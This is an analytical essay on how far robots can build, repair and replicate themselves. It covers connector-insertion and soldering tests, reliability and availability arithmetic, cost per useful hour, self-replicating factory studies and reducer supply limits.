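Scraping adds almost nothing to the price of a robot. If a machine tool needed 200 hours of scraping and then cut parts for 5,000 robots a year for 15 years, the scraping would come to about ten seconds per robot. But robots could not build the best machine tools without people until they had mastered scraping or found a substitute for it.

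### Tests of plugging and assembling

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated connecting cables inside a PC case "Significant limits in lab", the second lowest of five grades. No robot had attempted the whole job, which involves a cramped space and poor visibility. They gave assembling IKEA furniture the lowest grade, "Early research stage". In the best demonstration, a Berkeley robot positioned one kind of plank while a person drove the screws.

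Robots did better with plugs they could reach easily. In one experiment that Rivière and Denain cite, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector (a USB stick, HDMI, DisplayPort and USB-C) with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each.

The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug in connectors on flexible cables. In a December 2025 press release, CATL said the robots succeed more than 99% of the time and work as fast as an experienced worker (reported by Monika, *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing*). The robots plug test leads into finished battery packs (Yicai Global, *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant*), so they test the packs rather than build them. An investment firm belonging to a CATL co-founder has a stake in the robots' maker, Spirit AI (Caixin Global, *CATL Tests Humanoid Robots on Battery Production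 Lines*, 2025).

*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) reports results on a wider mix of skills, from turning a key to turning a sock inside out. On average, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and got through 72% of each task, which means many failures came late. A comparison model without pretraining on robot data completed none of the tasks.

Robots trained for a single job had reached much higher success rates years earlier. In *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2021), a robot learned to push an HDMI plug into a moving socket. In *InsertionNet 2.0* (2022), one method handled 16 insertion and threading tasks and was tested 200 times on each.

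Recent work has tried to reduce the preparation or handle more difficult materials. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026) needed about an hour of demonstrations for its five connector shapes. In *GaP* (2026), AI agents put together a program that has a robot touch a USB-C port and try points within a 1 cm square until the plug slides in. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) deals with floppy cable. In *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra steered an arm with written instructions and no training for the task.

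| Test | Date | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI plug, moving socket | 2021 | 1,637 of 1,637 | 1.1 seconds |
| 16 insertion and threading tasks | 2022 | at least 97.5% on each | at most 1.5 seconds |
| Four rigid connectors | by February 2026 | 100% | 27 seconds |
| Five connector shapes | February 2026 | 92.8% | – |
| USB-C cables | July 2026 | 121 of 130 | about 30 seconds |
| Flat ribbon cable, whole process | August 2026 | 67 of 80 | – |
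| 15 connector types, Astra | November 2026 | 136 of 150 | 378 seconds |
| Three connector types on a real PC, Astra | November 2026 | 29 of 30 | 282 seconds |

Most of the ribbon-cable robot's failures came while it was handling the cable, before the final push to insert it. It got the cable into position 86% of the time, and once the cable was lined up, it completed 49 of 50 insertions.

While working on the 15 connectors, Astra spent about 90% of its time thinking and looking, so faster models would speed it up greatly. In a quicker mode, with its earlier attempts still in memory, it plugged in a power cable in 96 seconds on average. It succeeded every time with large, loose plugs but only 78% of the time with the smallest, tightest ones.

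Astra could reason slowly because a separate controller handled the contact. The controller divided each movement into small steps and skipped any step that would have exceeded a set force limit. When Shan and colleagues removed this protection in simulation, successful insertions fell from eight in ten to none.

The PC test goes beyond the February rating but does not overturn it. Shan and colleagues changed the lighting, background and socket positions, and the arm still managed the task. But each trial began with the plug already in the gripper, and the three plugs (a power lead, an earphone jack and USB-A) normally go into the outside of a computer. Routing several cables through a crowded case is harder.

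### A robot that solders motors

The best evidence from a working factory comes from the South Korean motor line owned by the robot maker Neuromeka. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes automating the line's one remaining manual station, where a worker threaded three cables into a motor's circuit board and soldered them. Dedicated machines already wound the coils and welded the motor's core.

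The two-armed robot learned each task from less than 20 minutes of data, although the whole system took over a year to develop. A force sensor under the motor detects when a cable is stuck, and the robot then backs off by a few millimetres and tries again. It finished 108 motors in just over five hours, taking 159 seconds per motor compared with 141 for experienced workers. It succeeded in 322 of 324 cable operations.

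In both failures, the software registered the cable as in place before it was. Routine inspection caught them, and each took a person about 47 seconds to repair. General-purpose models have a similar weakness. In *TacZero* (2026), language models guided pegs into holes by touch, and in some failed trials the model reported that the peg had reached the bottom when it had jammed partway.

Robots can easily retry most failed attempts, so it helps if they can tell when they have failed. Astra failed 14 of 150 insertions, or 9.3%. If it could always recognise a failure, and each new attempt had the same chance of success, a second try would raise its success rate to 99.1% and a third to 99.9%. *Spacetime Optimal-Transport Attention for Visuo-Haptic Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) tests a version of this on a wiring connector. The robot usually took about ten seconds but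 ran out of time in 7 of 200 attempts. When the researchers simulated restarting every attempt that lasted more than 12 seconds, all 1,000 runs succeeded.

### Two thousand screws

Suppose a robot fastens each of a humanoid's 2,000 screws correctly with probability p. The expected number of faults is 2,000 × (1 − p), and the chance of no faults is p²⁰⁰⁰.

| Screws fastened correctly | Expected faults per robot | Robots with no fault | Faults in 10,000 robots |
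|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 13.5% | 20,000 |
| 99.999% | 0.02 | 98% | 200 |

Yaskawa's reported rate of more than 99.9% is somewhere between the two rows, perhaps close to the first. Inspection can close the gap between the rows. Powered screwdrivers can record how hard and how far they turn each screw, which reveals many stripped or crooked ones. If this check catches 99% of the faults and the robot fixes them, the number of faults per robot falls from two to 0.02, the same as if the robot fastened screws a hundred times more reliably.

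These calculations assume that faults occur at random. In practice, a worn screwdriver bit can spoil many screws in a row, which is worse for the affected robots but easier to notice.

High reliability also takes a long time to prove. As a rule of thumb, n successes without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ n. The 1,637 HDMI insertions therefore show only that the robot fails less than about 0.18% of the time. Proving a 99.999% success rate would take 300,000 screws driven without a failure, enough for 150 humanoids.

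### Where machines are ahead of people

Machines are already more precise than people at cutting and grinding metal, measuring the result and placing rigid parts in known positions. Robots trained for a single job can also match people at plugging in rigid connectors. A robot trained to plug in HDMI connectors took 1.09 seconds on average, and two people took 1.04.

Soldering may be the next task in which robots match human precision. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people six finished motors, two soldered by the robot and four by workers, and asked them to pick the two with the best-looking joints. The robot's motors got 78% of the votes, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Appearance is a weak guide to strength, but all six motors had passed the factory's tests.

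People are still better at handling loose cables and at finishing the surfaces that the best machine tools rely on. They also recover from faults nobody planned for, which is one reason a worker stays near the motor line.

Assembling reducers, which robots would need to do to build their own joints, falls between these cases. In *InsertAnything* (2026), a robot trained entirely in simulation to put pegs in holes then meshed real gears and plugged in connectors from electric-car batteries. Fitting the flexible ring of a strain-wave gear without damaging it is harder than meshing ordinary gears.

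## Whether robots can maintain and repair robots

Repairing a robot takes many of the same skills as building one, plus the ability to work out what has gone wrong. Timothy B. Lee expects robots to keep needing people for repairs, among other jobs. Robots can already recharge themselves, and software tracks their condition, but people still do nearly all the physical repairs.

### Availability

Availability is the share of time for which a machine is in working order:

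availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)

A robot that runs for an average of 99 hours between failures and takes an average of one hour to fix has an availability of 99%. To reach 99.99% with the same repair time, it would have to run for an average of 9,999 hours between failures. Over a year of two shifts a day, or about 4,000 hours, the robot would be out of action for an average of 40 hours at 99% availability and 24 minutes at 99.99%.

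Small differences in availability matter to factories because machines on a line depend on each other. If a line has 50 machines and a fault in one stops them all, the line runs only 61% of the time when each machine is available 99% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and 99.5% of the time when each is available 99.99% of the time. Real factories keep some half-finished parts between machines so that short stoppages don't spread.

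The table gives the running time between failures that a robot needs at three different repair times.

| Repair time | Needed for 99% | Needed for 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 hours | 833 hours |
| 1 hour | 99 hours | 9,999 hours |
| 48 hours | 4,752 hours | about 480,000 hours |

To be available 99.99% of the time, a robot that has to go back to its maker for two days after each failure would need to run for about 55 years between failures. With five-minute repairs, it could fail once every five weeks of continuous use. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, a March 2026 talk by Bogle and Corpuz, two engineers at the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics, also ranks fast recovery above preventing failures.

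Agility's humanoid, Digit, mostly carries plastic bins in warehouses and factories. In Tech Briefs' *From Simulation to Shop Floor*, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says customers often regard a 99% success rate as a failure because people have to step in so often, and that they need "multiple nines". The success rate is the share of tasks a robot completes, but failed tasks also take up working time. If a robot moves 1,000 bins in an eight-hour shift and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure, the robot loses 20 minutes a shift at a 99% success rate. It then works at most 96% of the time, even if none of its parts breaks. At 99.99%, it would need help once every ten shifts.

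Agility has shown that Digit can do paid work for long periods, but not that it rarely stops. *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (Agility Robotics) reports that the robot moved more than 100,000 totes at one GXO warehouse. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives a total of more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites. Neither total includes time lost to faults, so neither gives Digit's availability. Velagapudi himself says the industry has not yet reached the near-perfect reliability that widespread use requires.

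The 65,000 hours are also few compared with Agility's plans. The company assumes that its next model, Digit v5, will last five years, and wants it to work more than 20 hours a day. One robot would then run for about 36,500 hours, so the whole fleet has run for less than two planned lifetimes.

### How long robots last

The International Federation of Robotics assumes that industrial arms last 12 years. Jurkat and colleagues calculated from its figures that this implies 4% to 7% of the world's arms were retired each year between 1993 and 2019. If the number of arms were constant, the rate would be one-twelfth, or 8.3%. It is lower because sales have grown, so old arms make up a smaller share of the total. If sales grow 10% a year, a 12-year life implies a rate of between 4% and 5%.

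The 4% to 7% therefore results from the assumed lifetime and growing sales, and does not measure how often arms wear out. Economists who use the data often assume a loss of 10% a year instead. Either way, an arm typically stays in service for about a decade.

RethinkX's estimate of 25 cents an hour depends on 40,150 hours of use. An industrial arm on two shifts would run for about 48,000 hours in 12 years. RethinkX therefore assumes that a $10,000 humanoid can run for nearly as many hours as an established machine that costs several times more. Fraunhofer IPA finds that the actuators, gears, batteries and sensors available for humanoids only partly meet industrial requirements for robustness and service life.

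Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* is the most detailed field report on humanoid hardware. According to Figure, its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours at BMW's Spartanburg plant, equal to about 25 weeks of ten-hour weekday shifts, and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, three for each car. Figure describes hardware failures as minimal but does not say how many there were. The forearm failed most often. It packed three joints, electronics and cables into a small space and was hard to cool. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer.

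Figure wanted the robots to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human help during a shift. At the required 84 seconds a cycle, a ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles, so a robot could meet the first target and still load parts incorrectly in four of them. It would have to correct those mistakes itself to meet the second target. Assembly Magazine notes that Figure published no data on how well the robots met the targets.

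Loading parts for 30,000 cars at 84 seconds each would take 700 hours, but Figure counted 1,250. The robots could have spent the extra time waiting for the line, loading slowly or running tests, so these totals do not show that they kept up.

Figure 03 has since run for longer without a break. According to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*, three of the robots sorted packages for 200 hours with no hardware failure. By the rule of thumb for runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that failures are more than about 67 hours apart on average. If all three robots worked throughout, that lower bound rises to 200 hours. In Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, called the length of the run impressive but pointed out that the robots placed some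 packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and knocked one off the belt.

Humanoids may become obsolete before they wear out. Figure began retiring its whole Figure 02 fleet after the BMW project because it had a newer model. Agility's equipment is mostly robots working for customers, and in 2025 the company wrote $2.8 million off its value. In *Agility Robotics*, Sankar (2026), an investor at the venture firm Dynamo, takes this as a sign that older Digits are leaving service before the end of the five-year life Agility assumes, although Agility did not specify in its filing what it wrote off. If a buyer paid Agility's $220,000 for a Digit v5 and its installation, and replaced it after two years instead of five, the yearly cost including maintenance would rise from $80,000 to $146,000.

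### From charging to repair

Maintenance consists of charging a robot, monitoring it, diagnosing faults, swapping a broken module (a part that comes off as one unit) and repairing that module. Robots and their software do the charging and monitoring largely by themselves.

UBTECH's Walker S2 changes its own battery (Edwards, 2025, *UBTech unveils ‘world’s first’ humanoid robot to autonomously swap its own battery*). The robot carries two packs. When one runs low, after about two hours of walking or four of standing, the robot goes to a charging station, puts the used pack in a slot and installs a fresh one while the other pack keeps it powered. The swap takes less than three minutes, so it takes up about 2.4% of the working time of a robot that walks constantly.

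Boston Dynamics' new Atlas humanoid can also swap its own batteries. The company's *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists a battery life of four hours, or two with heavy lifting, and a charging time of an hour and a half. If Atlas had to stop and plug itself in during heavy work, it would be available only 57% of the time. With three-minute battery swaps, it would be available nearly 98% of the time, and one spare set of batteries would be enough because each set recharges before the other runs down.

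Batteries also wear out. At two hours a charge, a robot would need about 20,000 charges to work the 40,150 hours RethinkX assumes. If a pack lasted 3,000 charges, the robot would need seven packs over its life. RethinkX's 25-cent figure doesn't include replacement packs.

Monitoring is mostly a software job. Digit sends measurements and logs to Agility's computers almost continuously, and Bogle and Corpuz describe alerts that automatically call staff when the robots' condition falls below a set standard. Bogle and Corpuz treat the wireless network as a major source of trouble, because a robot that walks around a warehouse keeps losing its connection. Some of these faults need no physical repair, since Agility can update software and settings remotely. Its engineers also want the system to recover from many software faults without help.

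Diagnosis is easiest for industrial arms, which repeat the same movements thousands of times. An arm's controller already measures how much current each motor draws and how far each joint strays from its target. A worn gearbox usually needs more current for the same movement, so software can compare new readings with the arm's earlier ones and warn staff before the joint fails, allowing them to replace it during a planned break. A change in the pattern of regular gearbox errors, which engineers correct for in precise work, is also a sign of wear.

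Predicting faults is harder in a humanoid because it may lift a different box in a different posture each time. A rise in motor current could mean a failing joint or just a heavier box. Makers also need records of many failures to learn which readings precede them, and they have few such records for humanoids so far.

People swap the modules. Boston Dynamics says that anyone servicing Atlas can replace any of its limbs on site in under five minutes, and it plans to train and certify customers' maintenance staff. According to Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?*, technicians change the tools on Digit's arms. Velagapudi says there that customers have so far cared more about strength and durability than humanlike hands, and that a simple gripper has suited them best. A gripper also has fewer small joints to break.

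Agility has taken a first step towards robots that replace their own parts. In Ticong's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (2026), the company's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says engineers have had Digit remove one pair of hands and attach another in the laboratory. Replacing a broken hand is the same physical job but harder, since in the laboratory the robot starts with two working hands and somebody has already chosen the replacement. A robot with a broken hand might need another robot to take the hand off.

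People still have to repair the module itself. A technician must open a joint, find the damaged gear or board, replace it and test the result. This requires fine assembly, often with bent or dirty parts, which is still difficult for robots. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany have built a robotic system that takes machines apart and can change its method when a damaged machine no longer matches its design. Such a system could eventually open broken modules, but reassembling them is harder.

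### How design turns repair into assembly

A robot that comes apart into standard modules is much easier for another robot to repair. If the forearm fails, the repair robot can replace it without finding out which wire broke. It undoes a few fasteners, unplugs the forearm, plugs in a new one and checks that it works. Robots can already do most of these steps when the connector is rigid and easy to reach. They are bad at threading flexible cables through narrow spaces, which replacing a cable in the elbow would require. Figure removed the moving cables from its robot's wrist, which eliminated a likely cause of failure and a repair that would be hard to automate.

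The new part also has to behave like the old one. A replacement arm that is a millimetre longer puts the hand in the wrong place until the controller's model of the arm is updated. Figure built calibration tools to use on site at BMW so that different robots would perform alike, and a robot that changed its own arm would need something similar.

Modules move the difficult work to a repair shop, and the owner needs spares in the meantime. Suppose 100 robots each run for 4,000 hours a year and have a forearm fail every 1,250 hours. They would need 320 replacements a year. If the shop takes two weeks to mend each forearm, about 12 are away at any time, so the owner needs at least 12 spares. If left and right forearms differ, the owner needs a separate stock of each, so fewer kinds of part mean fewer spares. Fraunhofer IPA points out that humanoids have no standard hardware architecture, so a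 factory with robots from two makers would probably need two sets of spares and two kinds of training.

### The cost of a useful hour

This formula gives the cost of a useful hour:

cost per useful hour = (p + r + s) ÷ v

Here p is the purchase cost per running hour, r is the repair cost per running hour, s is the cost of supervision per running hour and v is the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's. The purchase cost per running hour is

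p = P ÷ (L × H × A)

where P is the price including installation, L is the robot's life in years, H is the number of hours it is meant to work each year and A is its availability. Electricity, at around 3 cents an hour, is small enough to leave out.

In RethinkX's case, P is $10,000, L is 5, H is 8,030, A and v are both 1, and repair and supervision costs are zero. With these values, the result is 25 cents.

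Holson's *Humanoid Robots* estimates the missing costs of repair and supervision. It assumes that a robot working one shift needs two repairs a year, or one about every 1,250 hours. Each repair costs $600 for shipping the robot to a workshop and back and $300 for the technician, which Holson rounds up to $1,000, or 80 cents per running hour. Supervision costs $2,000 a year, which adds another 80 cents an hour. That figure assumes that one remote operator paid $50,000 a year can look after 50 robots, and that a group of 20 robots takes up a tenth of the time of an on-site employee who costs $200,000 a year.

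Holson also allows a week for each service, so a robot that works 22 hours a day would lose 154 hours each time. This lowers its availability to 89% and raises the purchase cost to 28 cents an hour. The total cost is $1.88 an hour, more than seven times RethinkX's figure, even if the robot works as fast as a person. Repairs and supervision make up 85% of the total.

By Holson's figures from about 2024, robots were two to four times slower than people at simple handling and around ten times slower at fiddly work. They did best at carrying things over a distance, where they were less than twice as slow. Newer results vary more. Neuromeka's soldering robot takes only 13% longer than experienced workers, and Diez says a Digit at a Schaeffler factory in South Carolina feeds parts to an industrial washer faster than the machine can wash them. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra took nearly five minutes to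 push in one plug. Three to ten times slower is still a reasonable estimate for work that engineers have not specially arranged for the robot.

The table applies that range to RethinkX's robot and to a Digit v5 bought outright. The Digit figures include Agility's $36,000 yearly charge for software and maintenance but not supervision by the customer's staff.

| Robot and how it is used | At a person's pace | Three times slower | Ten times slower |
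|---|---|---|---|
| RethinkX's robot, purchase cost only | $0.25 | $0.75 | $2.50 |
| The same robot with Holson's repairs and supervision | $1.88 | $5.64 | $18.80 |
| As above, with one shift a day and a three-year life | $2.99 | $8.97 | $29.90 |
| Digit v5, 20 hours a day | $11 | $33 | $110 |
| Digit v5, one shift on weekdays | $38 | $115 | $385 |

Sankar puts the full cost of an American warehouse worker at $24 to $28 an hour. A $10,000 robot working day and night could do the same work for less, even at a tenth of a person's speed. Digit v5, which Agility offers by subscription at $8,500 a month, has to work at close to a person's pace for about two shifts a day to match the cost of labour. Sankar calculates that it reaches that point at about 330 hours a month.

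Speed matters most in these cases, because a faster robot spreads every other cost over more work. The $10,000 robot that works at a third of a person's speed costs $5.64 an hour, and doubling its speed halves that. Halving the cost of either repairs or supervision saves 21%. Halving the purchase price saves 7%, as does doubling the robot's life. Raising availability from 89% to 99.9% saves less than 2%. For Digit v5, whose costs are fixed each year, doubling the hours it works saves as much as doubling its speed, and halving the price saves 27% if it works 20 hours a day.

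The job can also limit how much speed is useful. Schaeffler gains nothing from a Digit that works faster than the washer unless the robot uses the spare time for another task.

This calculation makes availability look unimportant because it counts only the robot's own costs. If a stopped robot halts a production line that loses $1,000 an hour, downtime at 99% availability over 8,030 hours costs about $80,000 a year, 40 times the yearly purchase cost of a $10,000 robot. At 99.99% availability, the loss is about $800. A factory may therefore reasonably pay much more for a robot that hardly ever stops, while a warehouse with spare robots can accept one that fails every few weeks.

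Supervision is the most uncertain cost. Holson's ratio of 50 robots to an operator requires robots to recognise when they are stuck and call for help, since a person can watch only about five directly. At five robots to an operator, supervision would cost $4.41 an hour instead of 80 cents, and the useful hour in the $5.64 case would cost about $16.50.

Under the same assumptions, a hundred robots working 22 hours a day would need about six remote operators, one or two on-site staff and one repair technician across all shifts. At a third of human speed, the robots would do the work of about 107 people. Most of the roughly nine staff would be needed because robots get stuck, so reducing calls for help would cut staffing more than having robots repair each other.

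## How much of their own supply chain robots could run, and how fast they could multiply

Robots that could replace their own broken forearms would still need new forearms. Making them takes gear cutters, steel mills, chip factories and mines, and people run all of these. Engineers who study self-copying machines use the word closure for the share of its own parts, materials and work that a system can supply. Robots with full closure could multiply without people, but at 95% closure they could multiply only as fast as others delivered the remaining 5%.

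### Von Neumann's machine and its free parts

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann set out to show how a machine could copy itself. The logical obstacle seemed to be that a machine needs a description of itself to build a copy. The description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's answer was to use the description twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a machine that moves among spare parts with its instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and throws it back if not. When it has joined all the right parts, it copies the tape into the new machine without interpreting it, then switches the new machine on.

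This settles the logical question but leaves out the supply chain, because the parts are free and arrive finished. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that copying becomes trivial if the parts are good enough. For example, a robot could "reproduce" by pushing a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot. A claim that a machine can copy itself therefore means little without a list of what other people supplied.

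### A factory for the Moon

In 1979 a NASA working group estimated how long it would take to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. It would take 6,000 years if the machinery made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it first made more machinery (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

NASA followed this up in the summer of 1980 with a study that designed such a factory. Its 100-ton "seed" would contain robots to dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant to separate it into useful materials, workshops to turn these into parts, and robots to assemble the parts. A roof of solar cells would power everything. After a year of setting up, the seed would make 100 tons of its own components, or one complete copy, every working year.

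Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the 100 tons and the one year as trial values, and say the team chose the mass partly because rockets could plausibly deliver it. A later tally of the components came to between 63 and 146 tons, which is roughly compatible with the assumed 100 tons, but the tally used crude estimates.

The study's growth table counts two calendar years for each working year, probably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the long lunar night. If each factory builds its own copy, the number doubles every working year and reaches 512 after ten working years, or 20 calendar years. If all the factories work together on one copy at a time, each new one starts helping sooner, and the number grows about 2.7-fold each working year, to 12,367. Similarly, a bank deposit that earns 100% annual interest doubles in a year if the bank adds the interest once, at the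 end of the year, and grows 2.72-fold if the bank adds it continuously.

Full closure requires the factory to process all its own materials, generate its own energy and control its own operations. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space, which did not involve self-copying, had put the achievable closure for materials and parts at 90% to 96%. Engineers called the rest, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, "vitamin parts" because they are light but essential. Even if these made up only 4% of each factory, going from 512 factories to 1,024 would take about 2,050 tons of them, or some 80 Apollo-sized deliveries.

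Freitas and Zachary's calculations for raw materials show why the last few per cent are so expensive. They define an extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of soil the factory has to process for each kilogram of machinery it makes:

extraction ratio = share of an element in the machinery ÷ (share in the soil × share the plant recovers)

If an element makes up 1% of the machinery and 0.1% of the soil, and the plant recovers 93% of it, the factory must process about 11 tonnes of soil per tonne of machinery, a ratio of 11. One pass through the soil can yield every element, so the element that is scarcest relative to need sets the ratio for the whole factory. The lunar design used 18 elements and needed a ratio of 45 for full closure, meaning it would import no materials. A factory with the 84 elements that American industry uses would need a ratio of nearly 3,000. But both could reach 90%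 closure with a ratio between 2 and 14, so Freitas and Zachary suggest that importing the last 5% to 10% may be cheaper than making it.

Machines have a similar problem, because each one added to fill a gap in the factory contains parts of its own, and some of these need further machines. If each added part creates a need for r new ones on average, a factory that starts with 100 missing parts ends up adding 100 ÷ (1 − r) parts. That is 200 parts if r is 0.5 and 1,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. The human economy as a whole makes all its own machines, using its existing machines and workers, but Freitas and Zachary say nobody knows the smallest economy that could do the same.

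### What machines have copied so far

The study proposed to reach closure in stages. Robots would first assemble other robots from ready-made modules, then from smaller and smaller components, and finally build the machines that make the components. NASA's leadership changed in 1981, and the new leaders did not fund the plan. Machines that others have built since, and a few built earlier, have mostly achieved one part of it.

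| Machine | What it did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Lionel Penrose's blocks, 1950s | A linked pair made loose blocks link up in the same way | Shaped blocks, and somebody to shake the tray |
| FANUC's two-armed robot, 1998 | Assembled smaller robots | Finished parts, programming, maintenance |
| LEGO robot by Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian, early 2000s | Found modules and joined them into a copy of itself | Modules, including the motors and controller |
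| RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, late 2000s | Printed many of its own plastic parts | Motors, electronics, metal rods, plastic, and all the assembly |

The FANUC robot comes closest to industrial use. FANUC opened its first robot factory designed to run without workers in 1981, but the factory could not compete on cost and the company eventually closed it. In the 1998 replacement, a robot with a camera and six force sensors assembled other robots "given parts", in Freitas and Merkle's words. FANUC does not now claim automatic assembly for whole arms, so the method may have suited only some models.

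A factory can sometimes make all its own parts but still need people to run it. Freitas and Merkle describe a $3.2 million assembly plant that can produce more than 700 kinds of small factory housed in shipping containers, including ones that make machine tools, ball bearings and generators. The plant may be able to make everything it contains, though its suppliers don't claim this. It still couldn't control its own work, but AI might now be able to do that.

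### Why larger systems copy themselves more slowly

Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against weight for 126 living species and nine actual or proposed machines. They found that:

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^¼

Here t is the copying time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. A system twice as heavy takes 19% longer to copy itself, and one 10,000 times as heavy takes ten times as long. Small systems move their materials shorter distances, and small organisms take less time to grow.

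The formula fits machines only loosely. It predicts that the 100-ton lunar factory would take ten years to copy itself, but the design puts the time at one year. A 443-ton space probe should take about 14 years, but its designer estimated 53.7. The machines' times are also weak evidence, since most are for designs that nobody has built, and the lunar factory's year was an assumption. The LEGO robot copies itself far faster than its weight predicts. Freitas and Merkle explain that copying time also depends on how many parts a machine has and how finished they are when it gets them.

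The rule fails for a whole economy. Under it, a million tons of factories would take 100 years to copy themselves. American manufacturers' plants must weigh far more than that, yet they produce goods worth as much as their buildings and equipment in about two years. Economies grow by adding many modest machines side by side, so the rule is a better guide to a single self-contained factory than to a robot industry.

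Freitas and Merkle also doubt that large self-copying machines would make money. Growing a millionfold takes 20 doublings, which they estimate would take 2 to 20 years, but venture capitalists want a return within 3 to 5. The factory might also be obsolete by the time it was big enough. This objection is strongest for a factory that sells nothing while it grows, whereas a robot maker sells robots from the start and can redesign them between generations.

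### What one scarce part does to growth

Suppose 10,000 robots can double their number every year and make everything they need except gearbox sets. Each new robot requires one set, and an outside supplier can make 500,000 sets a year.

| Year | Robots if the supply is unlimited | Robots if the supply is capped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 2.6 million |
| 15 | 330 million | 5.1 million |
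| 20 | 10 billion | 7.6 million |

The cap on gearbox sets makes no difference for the first six years. After that, the fleet grows by 500,000 robots a year no matter how many robots are available to build more, so growth becomes linear instead of exponential. By the twentieth year the fleet is growing only 7% a year. But if each robot lasts five years, the fleet stops growing at 2.5 million, because every new gearbox set goes into a replacement.

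The robot fleet's growth depends on how fast suppliers can increase output of the gearbox set, the part robots can't make, whether that set is 10% of the robot or 0.1%. A small share does keep the robot cheap. If suppliers raised output by 32% a year, the fleet's annual growth rate would eventually settle at 32% too, whatever its own copying time.

People could also be the scarce input. In their debate, Cotra suggested that a largely automated economy might need only thousands of people alongside millions of robots, while Lee thought it would need tens of millions of people because the remaining tasks are so scattered. Even Lee's figure would allow a lot of growth. If one person could keep 100 robots working, ten million people could support a billion robots. The number of people needed matters more to Cotra's question of whether AI could survive without humans than to how fast robots could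 multiply over the next decade.

### The parts that would run out first

Denain and Rivière worked out how many humanoids the world could build each year if it used its entire supply of each part for them, and found that reducers would run out first.

| Part | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
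| Strain-wave reducers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | – | – | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | – | – | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | – | – | 4.5 million |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are nowhere near a limit. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the world's camera output.

The ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year is about 30 times the number built in 2025. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach that ceiling in 2028. The practical limit is lower, because makers of industrial arms will keep buying many of the same reducers. If humanoid makers got half the supply, they could build 250,000 robots a year. Tesla's goal of building 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027 would take about twice the world's current output of reducers, if Optimus used the same mix of reducers.

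Better hands would further reduce the number of humanoids that makers could build with today's output of reducers. Denain and Rivière's example robot has simple hands, and they think very dexterous ones could triple the number of reducers it needs. If all the extra reducers were small strain-wave gears, each robot would need 56 of these gears instead of 12, and today's output of them would be enough for only about 214,000 humanoids. Makers might avoid this by using simple grippers.

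The ceiling can rise, because reducers are much easier to make than chips. They don't need clean rooms and have far looser tolerances. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily and accepting low margins. They also work close to the robot makers, so they can change designs quickly. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand surged, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold and support 5 to 15 million a year.

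The lower forecast looks cautious, because a supplier that kept growing as fast as the reducer maker Leaderdrive did in 2025 would be nearly seven times as large by 2030. Reducer supply is therefore likely to slow the growth of humanoids for some years but not stop it.

### Forethought's two estimates of doubling time

Forethought tried to estimate how fast robots could double in number if they did all the physical work, with today's machinery and abundant AI to direct them. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

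The first method asks how long factories take to produce their own value:

doubling time = value of buildings and equipment ÷ value added per year

Dividing the value of a factory's physical capital by the value it adds each year gives the number of years it takes to add value equal to its own worth. Value added is what the factory's output is worth minus the materials and services it buys. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $0.5 billion of value a year takes two years. For US manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives $2.6 billion of value added from $5.4 billion of physical capital, which also comes to about two years. Forethought prints the fraction upside down, but its worked examples divide capital by value added.

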